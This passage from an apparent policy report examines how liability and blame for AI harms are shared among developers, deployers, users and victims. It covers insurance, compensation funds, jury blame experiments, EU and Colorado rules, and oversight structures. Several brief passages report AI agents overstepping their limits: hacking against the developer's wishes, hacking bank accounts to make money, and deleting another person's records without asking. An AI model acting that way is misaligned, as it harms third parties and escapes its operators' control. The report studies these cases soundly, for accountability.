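The attack also prompted proposals in Congress. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley called for AI developers to be held to the same standards as makers of defective products (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The next day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Law360's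 *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

Criminal liability would be a bigger change than civil liability. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, which poorly describes a developer whose agents do so against its wishes. Criminal guilt also does not divide into shares, so a developer could not reduce its guilt by showing that the operator was guilty too. Criminal liability would therefore avoid diluting responsibility, but it would be unfair to a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. A criminal rule would be easier to defend if it punished reckless testing rather than every attack by an agent.

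### Insurance

The choice between several and joint liability matters most when a responsible party cannot pay, and compulsory insurance makes that less likely. If the law had required the developer in the clinic case to carry $500,000 of insurance, the developer could have paid its $375,000 share, and the patient would have collected the full $900,000 under any of the rules in the table. Many countries require drivers to carry liability insurance for this reason.

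An insurer also has a reason to check its customers. It could charge a developer less for running the skipped test, or refuse coverage until the developer runs it. But insurers need a record of past accidents to set a fair price, and AI systems change so quickly that last year's accidents may be of little use in predicting next year's. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their ordinary policies.

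AI errors can also happen all at once. A car insurer can count on its customers not all crashing on the same day, so it can use everyone's premiums to pay for the few who crash. If a thousand clinics use the same dosing assistant, a single bad update could injure patients at all of them, and the claims might bankrupt an insurer that covered all the clinics.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear reactor operators share losses that are too large for one insurer. Each operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a financial stake in its competitors' safety. AI developers could pool their largest risks in the same way, although deciding which companies belong in the pool would be much harder than counting reactors.

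The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a different use of insurance in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Damages cannot deter a disaster so large that no company or insurer could pay for it. Weil would therefore let courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have become such a disaster. He would also require developers to insure against those awards. A court would have to estimate how close a small accident came to becoming a catastrophe, which is even harder than filling in the clinic table.

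### Compensation funds

A fund can pay victims without deciding who caused the harm. The United States has used one for vaccine injuries since 1988. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for every disease it prevents, finances the fund. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it, but the government can rebut this. Victims must normally apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer.

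Britain has changed its rules on compensation for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Victims had often inhaled asbestos at several workplaces, and doctors could not tell which exposure had caused the disease. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that each careless employer owed only a share based on its contribution to the risk. Many employers had gone bankrupt, so victims would have lost much of their compensation. Within three months, Parliament restored joint and several liability for the disease. This did not help people who could find neither a former employer nor its insurer, so a 2014 law created a fund for them, paid for by a levy on employers' insurers.

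The new European directive allows member states to use or create compensation schemes when nobody is liable or the liable companies are bankrupt. In the clinic case, such a fund could cover the $275,000 shortfall, and the supplier and the clinic would pay only their own shares. A whole industry would bear the cost instead of the patient or the two companies that happened to be solvent.

A fund could also help people injured by AI agents that nobody can trace. It would need a rule for recognising these injuries, which is harder to write for AI than for vaccines. A severe allergic reaction within hours of an injection is recognisable as a vaccine injury, but a wrong dose, a lost job or a drained bank account has many ordinary causes. Without strict limits, the fund might pay for misfortunes unrelated to AI.

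If every developer pays the same levy per user, the fund also gives developers less reason to take care, because one that skips its tests pays no more than one that runs them. A fund could instead pay the patient immediately and then reclaim the money from any company it could prove was careless. But it would need the records that the patient did not have, so a fund works best alongside a requirement that companies keep them.

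## How people assign blame among users, deployers, victims and machines

Legal rules for dividing a loss usually start from percentages of fault, and in American trials a jury often sets them. The money a victim receives therefore depends partly on how ordinary people assign blame. Psychologists have long studied how people judge one another, and some now run experiments in which participants can also blame an AI system.

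### The path model of blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) argue that people assign blame by asking several questions in order, a theory now known as the path model of blame. An observer who notices that something bad has happened first asks whether a person or other agent caused it. If so, the observer asks whether the agent meant to do it. An agent who acted on purpose receives little blame if the reasons justified the act and a lot if they did not. If the harm was unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and then whether the agent could have (capacity).

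Nobody in the clinic case meant to injure the patient, so blame depends on what each party should have done and could have done. The developer should have run its test and was able to. The clinician perhaps should have questioned the dose, but the clinic had switched off the warning that would have made the error easier to notice. An observer who followed the model would blame the developer more than the clinician.

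*Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (2010) found that only ratings of how much each person had caused the harm predicted blame. *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* (Niemi and Young, 2014) suggests that victim-blaming may be an exception to the standard models of blame. Victim-blaming matters for compensation because many courts reduce a victim's award by the victim's share of the fault.

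### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system. When a system that the operator only partly controlled fails, the operator takes the blame and people still think the technology is sound.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly showed how much cooling water was left, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which was full. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then stalled the plane, killing all 228 people. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus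 already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes in both cases, but objects that the people who designed and managed the systems received too little attention. Her counterexample is the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose technicians largely escaped blame for its overdoses. They had no way to see that it had malfunctioned, and the press reported the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Blame is therefore probably least reliable in the first days after an accident.

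### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel to take over if the system failed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the driver. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone, and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

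Headlines first focused on Uber but shifted within days to the distracted driver, Vasquez, MIT Technology Review observed. The day after the crash, a newspaper quoted Tempe's police chief saying Uber would probably not be at fault. The NTSB later named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

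Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program Uber employees used for work, and that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee.

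Vasquez fits Elish's idea only in part. She had one clear duty and could have met it by watching the road, so she would get a good deal of blame under the path model. But Uber also had a duty to prevent the crash, and more ways to do it. It could have let the car brake, put a second person in it, or checked whether its drivers were paying attention. Vasquez's conviction is less unfair than the lack of any charge against the company.

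### When a person and a machine both make mistakes

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested whether people generally blame a machine less than a person. In their first study, they asked 786 Americans about imaginary cars with a main driver and a standby driver, either of which could be a person or a machine. In one story, the main driver was on a safe course until the standby driver swerved into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the standby driver failed to intervene. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. The table shows the combined averages.

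| Main driver | Standby driver | Only standby errs: main | Only standby errs: standby | Both err: main | Both err: standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21 | 84 | 74 | 74 |
| Person | Machine | 19 | 84 | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 16 | 87 | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 22 | 81 | 68 | 69 |

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed a machine about as much as a person. When both drivers made mistakes, people blamed a machine much less if its partner was a person rather than another machine. The person's blame rating hardly changed, so the gap came mainly from leniency towards the machine.

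A second study found the same pattern, but the effect disappeared in a third, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of machines do not explain the leniency.

Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore put too little pressure on carmakers, and suggest that national safety rules may have to make up for it. The Miami verdict against Tesla fits their prediction because it put most of the fault on the driver. But a single verdict is weak support, especially since that driver was pressing the accelerator.

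Newer experiments seem to conflict. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants judged a story in which a user asked an AI system to make money and it hacked into bank accounts. Their blame ratings averaged 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a person and an AI shared moral responsibility as teammates, people shifted it towards the person. Both results are compatible with those of Awad and colleagues if people blame a machine heavily when it alone seems to have gone wrong, and less when a person beside it should have done better. The hacking story also involved only a user and an AI, so participants had no developer to blame.

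*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants, of how people blame developers, users and AI systems when an AI system makes a harmful decision, such as giving a patient too low a priority for treatment. Participants placed substantial blame on both developers and users. Whether the system explained its decision made no difference unless the explanation was discriminatory, which mostly increased blame for the developer. More serious harm mostly increased blame for the user. Blame for the AI system depended chiefly on whether participants thought a machine was a suitable thing to blame.

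Participants who blamed the AI system did not blame its developer less. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm*, a related paper by some of the same researchers, 572 people judged 37 scenarios. They held both users and developers legally responsible and expected developers to pay more.

When people rate each party's blame separately, they can give every party a lot of it. A jury's percentages must add up to 100, so any fault assigned to an AI system would reduce somebody else's share. Courts do not let juries assign fault to an AI system, because it cannot be a defendant or pay damages. A juror who blames the machine must therefore shift that blame to a person or a company.

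### The mock-juror experiment

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, published in November 2026, measured how people assign blame in an experiment with 199 Americans recruited online. Each participant judged two of four invented cases. In every case, a victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used an AI tool and the company that had deployed it.

| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
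| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools and shared the recordings. A scammer used one of them to make her husband pay a ransom. |
| Weight-loss plan | A man gave a friend an AI diet plan and added his own advice to fast. The friend ignored the plan's warning about kidney conditions, and the fasting damaged his kidneys. |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI tool. The company trained the tool on it, and other users extracted long passages. |
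| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI tool to fix his slow website. It deleted business records that a neighbour kept on the same server. |

The experiment had three phases. In the first, participants answered yes-or-no questions based on the path model, then divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the AI system was not a legal person and could bear no fault, so they divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the payments as they typed.

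The path model predicted who would receive more fault but not how much. The researchers compared pairs of parties that the participant judged had both caused the harm unintentionally. In the second phase, when one party had more of the two remaining factors, obligation and capacity, it received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. When both parties had the same factors, their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% for shuffled shares.

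Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. They did so much more often for the leaked manuscript and the data loss than for the other two cases, in which the AI company had not contributed to the harm. One participant gave the AI system 65% of the fault for the data loss because it had deleted the records without asking, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another blamed the AI system less because they thought its deployer should have taught it better. People who saw more of a mind in the AI tools they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI system.

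### Two measures of blame leakage

The researchers use the term "blame leakage" for fault that is first assigned to the AI system but ends up with the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They illustrate it with three participants who had all divided the fault for the leaked manuscript the same way.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, by all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
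| If the deployer took the AI system's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all three shares grew in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Participant A's second division | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B's second division | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C's second division | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Under the absolute measure, the deployer should take the AI system's whole share, so A's answer has no leakage, while B moved 8 points to the victim and the user, and C moved 25. Under the proportional measure, everyone's share can grow at the same rate, which here means dividing each by 0.85. B did almost exactly that, so only C's answer counts as leakage. If the court reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, C's change would cost the victim $15,000 of a $100,000 loss.

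Participants gave the AI system some fault in 97 of the answers that passed the check. On the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of these (73%). It leaked only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. On the proportional measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The researchers left two answers out of this measure because they gave the AI system all the fault and so could not be scaled up.

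The higher figure is relevant if a deployer should answer for its AI system as an employer answers for an employee. The lower figure is better evidence of a tilt against victims and users, because a participant who scales up everyone's share may think that the parties should split the AI system's part. Even the lower figure may include some changes participants would have made anyway, because no group repeated the division with the AI system still on the list.

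The participants also differed from a real jury. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. The participants read a paragraph about each case and decided alone, whereas jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and then deliberate. Discussion might correct a juror who blames the victim for the machine's mistake, or it might spread that juror's reasoning to the others.

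### Liability thresholds and a proposed exception

Some liability rules give a sympathetic juror a reason to adjust the percentages. If a defendant becomes jointly liable at 51% of the fault, raising a deployer's share from 50% to 51% could let the victim collect the full damages from the deployer. In the third phase, two thirds of the participants learned a rule with a threshold, either one like this for defendants or one that gives victims nothing if their own fault is too high. The others learned rules without thresholds.

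Participants who learned of a threshold rarely crossed it. They did so in 10 of 258 answers, nine times in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, 3 of 131 answers crossed the same thresholds. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, but together they made an outcome favourable to the victim about 4 percentage points more likely.

Participants who moved a share across a threshold and explained their decision did not mention the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, reasoning that the company might have assured the user that the manuscript would be safe, though the case description mentioned no such assurance. Another repeated an earlier explanation almost word for word while cutting the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation.

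The researchers propose that American legislators make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable when they cause one indivisible injury. Deployers usually have more money than users, so a victim could still collect if a jury assigned too much blame to the user. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. Because few participants in the experiment changed their findings to reach a threshold, the researchers think juries would rarely invent fault to make an innocent deployer pay. But participants did not know whether the user could pay, and jurors would be most tempted to invent fault if they knew the user could not.

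Joint liability would not help a victim whose own share had grown. A more direct remedy would be to let juries assign the AI system a share of the fault and add it to the deployer's, as courts sometimes do with employees and employers. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court treated the employer as 64% at fault. In the manuscript example, the deployer would bear 55%, and the victim's and user's shares would stay as the participants first set them. California's ban on blaming the AI does not go this far, because it removes a defence without assigning the machine's share to anyone.

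Such a rule would need to specify which company is responsible for the AI system. The experiment treated the developer and the deployer as one company because two businesses can settle their shares by contract. In the clinic case they are separate, and the patient signed neither company's contract. Adding the assistant's share to the clinic's would charge the clinic for a fault that the developer's skipped test might have caught. Adding it to the developer's would leave the patient depending on a company with only $100,000.

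## Assigning duties before harm occurs

A court that divides fault after an injury must work out what each company did and how much difference it made, often after the evidence is gone. A law can avoid some of this work by stating beforehand what each company must do. In the clinic case, the court could then check whether the developer ran a required test, without having to fill in the whole table of harms. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if lawmakers meant the law to prevent that kind of injury. The patient must still show that the breach caused the harm.

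Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes four grounds for assigning duties: control over the system, ability to foresee harm, benefit from the system, and capability to carry out the duty. These grounds can conflict. For example, a small developer may be the only company that can change a model but lack the money to test it thoroughly. Control should usually count most, because giving a duty to a company that cannot change anything achieves nothing.

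### When a deployer becomes the provider

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. Its most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and lending. The provider, or developer, must assess such a system before selling it, keep technical documentation and correct faults. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" to oversee it. A deployer with reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider and the regulator.

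Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, according to the current text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. A modification is substantial, roughly, if the original provider did not plan for it and it affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the Act.

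The clinic probably did not become the provider by switching off a warning that the developer let customers control, though it may have broken its duty to follow the instructions. It might have become the provider if it had retrained the assistant on its own patients' data, and probably would have if it had set up a general chatbot to recommend doses.

The original provider then loses that role but must help the new one by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and ways the system fails, and allowing access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could therefore ban medical uses in its terms, and a clinic that ignored the ban would take on all the provider's duties without getting the documents. That is harsh, but the clinic can find out before treating anyone that it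 has no lawful way to use the chatbot for medical purposes.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with companies that supply tools, services or components for it, setting out the information and access they will give. Data is not among the listed supplies, so it is unclear whether the seller of the patient records would have to sign one. Teichmann notes that it is also unclear how much a company can fine-tune a model before it becomes the provider of a new one.

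Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The dosing assistant would probably fall under the later date. One reason for the delay was that too few technical standards were ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the high-risk standards.

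Systems already on the market are also exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. This could discourage some safety improvements, because a developer that substantially improved an old assistant would lose the exemption.

### The documents Colorado requires

Section 6-1-1702 of the Colorado law on automated decisions requires developers to pass information to deployers. The Colorado General Assembly listed five things:

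- the system's intended uses and known harmful uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks, including when not to use it
- instructions for using and monitoring it and for human review
- the information a deployer needs to explain decisions to the people affected

A developer must also tell deployers about important updates and changes within a reasonable time. It must keep its version numbers, change logs and notices for at least three years. It may withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the deployer if it has withheld information needed to explain decisions.

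These rules are weak because they cover only what developers know. The developer in the clinic case skipped a test, so it might not have known that its assistant recommended dangerous doses, in which case it would have had nothing to disclose. A developer that tested thoroughly would have to disclose a longer and more alarming list of problems. Requiring developers to state which tests they ran would remove the advantage of skipping them, since an empty list of tests is itself a warning.

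The patient could not use the section anyway. It exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees and most health-care providers, except when they make employment decisions. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting.

### When another company holds the evidence

A company may be legally required to explain a decision but unable to do so. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that businesses often record what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or settings that shaped the result. Service providers also update their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn, and without version records nobody can tell which version made a disputed decision.

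The clinic would face this problem if a regulator asked it to explain the wrong dose. It could show what the clinician saw, but it would have to get most of the other answers from elsewhere.

| Question after the injury | Record that would answer it | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Which version recommended the dose? | Version number and change log | Developer |
| What information did it use? | Patient data, prompt and retrieved documents | Clinic and developer |
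| Was the warning on? | Dated history of settings | Clinic |
| Had anyone tested that version? | Test plan and results | Developer |
| Which records taught it the wrong dose? | List linking each batch of data to a training run | Developer and supplier |

The companies that hold these records may have reasons not to share them. For example, the test results could prove that the developer was careless. A developer could also delete or alter a version, as the experiments on data attribution showed. As a precaution, the developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code calculated from the model's parameters, with an outsider at release. An investigator could later use it to check whether the developer had handed over the right copy.

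Records also have to last long enough for an injured person to use them in a lawsuit. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A European patient normally has three years to sue for a defective product after learning of the injury and who is responsible, so a clinic that kept logs only for the minimum period might delete the evidence before the patient sued. Colorado's three-year minimum is better. Longer storage does increase the risk to privacy, since logs of medical decisions contain private information that a hacker could steal.

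Regulators can obtain evidence that companies will not give one another. The AI Act now lets the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, order companies to explain their systems, provide access to them and preserve documents. These powers mainly cover systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and they do not cover medical devices, so national authorities would have to investigate the dosing assistant.

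Developers also need information from deployers. Brown (2023) argues in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that deployers need a way to report problems to whichever company can fix them. If another clinic had reported a strange dose earlier, the developer could have warned everyone.

### Four responsibilities inside one company

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code's rules for the most serious risks apply only to the most advanced models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed these rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies. A company may still have a duty without any particular employee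 being responsible for it.

Commitment 8 of the Code requires each of these companies to allocate four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | Who normally holds it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or an independent body | Supervise how the company manages risk |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them | Manage the risks their own work creates |
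| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Assess risks and check how others manage them |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar | Tell the board whether the system works |

Ownership goes to the people who can change the product. They also have the most to gain from releasing it, so someone else has to monitor them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) similarly advises companies to put development and testing under separate management.

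The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses mainly on these four responsibilities because they most need clarification, and it offers a checklist for allocating them. It also covers the related requirements that the company give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and that it promote a healthy attitude to risk. The Code's examples of such an attitude include staff who feel able to raise concerns and a ban on punishing people who report risks to the authorities.

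Much of this resembles the "three lines of defence" used in banking, in which managers own risks, a separate department monitors them, and auditors check both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) recommended the model for AI companies. But in 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* that the model had blurred responsibilities and given banks a false sense of security, and that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. The Code's requirement to provide resources addresses part of this problem, but a well-funded chief risk officer may still lack the status to challenge the head of research.

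### Named managers in banks and public companies

The same commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Britain responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but they must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably.

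The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and there was no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

One case shows that a named manager can be held responsible for a supplier's work. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system, and failures locked many customers out. A sister company, SABIS, had built the system with many subcontractors. In 2023 the regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that SABIS was ready, even though the work belonged to another company. TSB had already been fined £48.65 million.

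Better evidence that personal stakes change behaviour comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bank managers could lose their own money if their bank failed. New laws protected the wife's property in marriages after a certain date, so managers who married later had less to lose. In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) found that banks run by these later-married managers borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. However, a fine that an employer may partly make up through pay is a weaker threat than the loss of household wealth.

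After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to personally certify its financial reports. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

The evidence on certification's value is mixed. Just before the act passed, regulators ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear to their accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that investors barely reacted. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that shares in bank holding companies rose. Certification may have told investors more about banks because outsiders find bank accounts hard to judge.

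Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, found that companies manipulated their accounting less after the act but more often changed their real operations to improve their figures, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The act changed many things at once, including the supervision of auditors, so the study cannot isolate the effect of certification. It does suggest that an AI executive who has to certify the results of a particular safety test may make sure the model passes that test and neglect dangers it does not cover.

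An executive who signs a false certification can also sometimes plead ignorance successfully. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was one of the first chief executives to face trial for false certification. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty in the fraud, but Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The British standard is stricter in this respect because a manager can be at fault for not finding out.

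### Sagan on adding more guards

Regulators often respond to a failure by adding another check. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that an extra check can make things worse. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites.

The guards may be dangerous themselves. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help thieves. The chance that at least one is willing is about 0.5% with five guards and 4.9% with fifty. Safety equipment can also cause accidents. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a precaution came loose and blocked the coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt.

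People may also work less carefully because someone else is checking. If one reviewer catches 90% of errors, two equally careful reviewers working independently would catch 99%. But if each relaxes and catches only 60%, together they catch 84%, fewer than one careful reviewer would. The second reviewer helps only if each still catches more than about 68%.

Finally, an organisation may take bigger risks because it feels safer. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a launch in unusually cold weather. Engineers had warned that the cold could affect the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but managers took some comfort from the backup seal, which the cold also affected.

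Sagan's argument rests mostly on reasoning and individual accidents, but a study of nurses giving medicines supports part of it. In *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of them. For more than 90% of these, the second nurse already knew the first one's answer, and only about 1% were checked independently. Required double checks were not associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, though careful nurses may have been more likely to ask for a check.

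The findings suggest that a rule requiring two signatures often leads to little independent checking. They do not show that independent checks are useless, because there were hardly any to study. In the clinic case, a program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit would add more protection than a second clinician looking at the same screen, because the program works the same way whether or not a person is also checking. Airports keep their screeners alert by adding fake weapons to some of the X-ray images. A company could do the same by adding deliberate errors to the material its reviewers check, and would find out how many they miss.

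### Scapegoats and everyone else

A company that names one responsible person may choose someone who has no power to prevent the harm, and everyone else may stop paying attention.

A clinic could satisfy a careless regulator by naming a junior nurse as the overseer of its dosing assistant. If the nurse could not switch the assistant off or delay treatment, the appointment would mainly provide someone to blame. The AI Act's requirement that overseers have authority should help, but a clinic could easily write that authority into a job description without granting it in practice. A better test is whether the overseer has ever stopped or delayed the system, and what happened to them afterwards.

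The company should also remain liable, so that blaming one person doesn't protect everyone else. TSB paid far more than its former manager did, so it had little to gain by blaming him.

If putting one person in charge leads others to relax, the effect on safety depends on how much they relax. Suppose each of nine reviewers would independently catch 20% of serious errors, so together they catch about 87%. If the company puts one of them in charge, who then catches 80%, and the other eight stop looking, the share caught falls to 80%. If the other eight still catch 5% each, the group does about as well as before. An owner who catches 90% alone does better than the original group.

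Moriarty's staged thefts and the experiment on AI teams with a safety lead both support naming a responsible person, but neither lasted long enough to show whether everyone else would become careless over months or years. Britain's regime tries to prevent such carelessness by applying basic rules of conduct to nearly all bank staff, so a junior employee who ignores a problem can also be penalised.

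Airlines give the captain final authority, but they also make everyone in the crew responsible for speaking up and train them to challenge mistakes. Salas and colleagues (2006), in *Does Crew Resource Management Training Work?*, reviewed evaluations of this training and found that it generally improved crews' knowledge and behavior. Its effect on safety was unclear, partly because accidents are so rare.

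### Failures and remedies

The table lists the main ways shared responsibility fails and the most promising remedy for each. The last column rates the evidence for the remedy, which is often weaker than the evidence that the problem exists.

| Failure | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Companies cannot see what others in the chain did | Required documents, logs and access rights | Weak: most of the rules do not apply yet |
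| Many owners can each refuse to license their data | Joint or compulsory licences | Mixed: established in music, disputed for AI training |
| Dividing the penalty makes carelessness cheaper than care | Require care from whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and make that party pay in full if it is careless | Strong in theory, but courts may choose the wrong party |
| Each witness leaves it to the others | Ask one person to act | Strong for short, simple tasks |
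| AI agents each do their own part and neglect the whole | A safety lead who can change any file, and written safety requirements | Moderate: large gains on one task, smaller ones on another, one company's models |
| No member could have prevented the outcome alone | Let someone who can see the earlier choices decide last | Proved for some procedures, and impossible for others |
| A wrongdoer cannot pay | Joint liability or compulsory insurance | Strong that victims recover more, unclear whether companies take more care |
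| Jurors move an AI system's fault to victims and users | Add its share to that of the company responsible for it | Weak: nobody has tested it with jurors |
| A developer alters its model before an audit | Deposit a fingerprint and keep an unaltered copy | Weak: technically sound, but untested in disputes over AI |
| Executives plead ignorance | Written personal responsibilities, with a duty to find out | Moderate: good historical evidence on personal stakes, mostly opinion surveys on the modern rules |
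| Checkers rely on one another | Independent checks of different kinds | Moderate for the problem, weak for the remedy |
| The named person has no power | Real authority and resources, with the company still liable | Weak: mainly individual cases |
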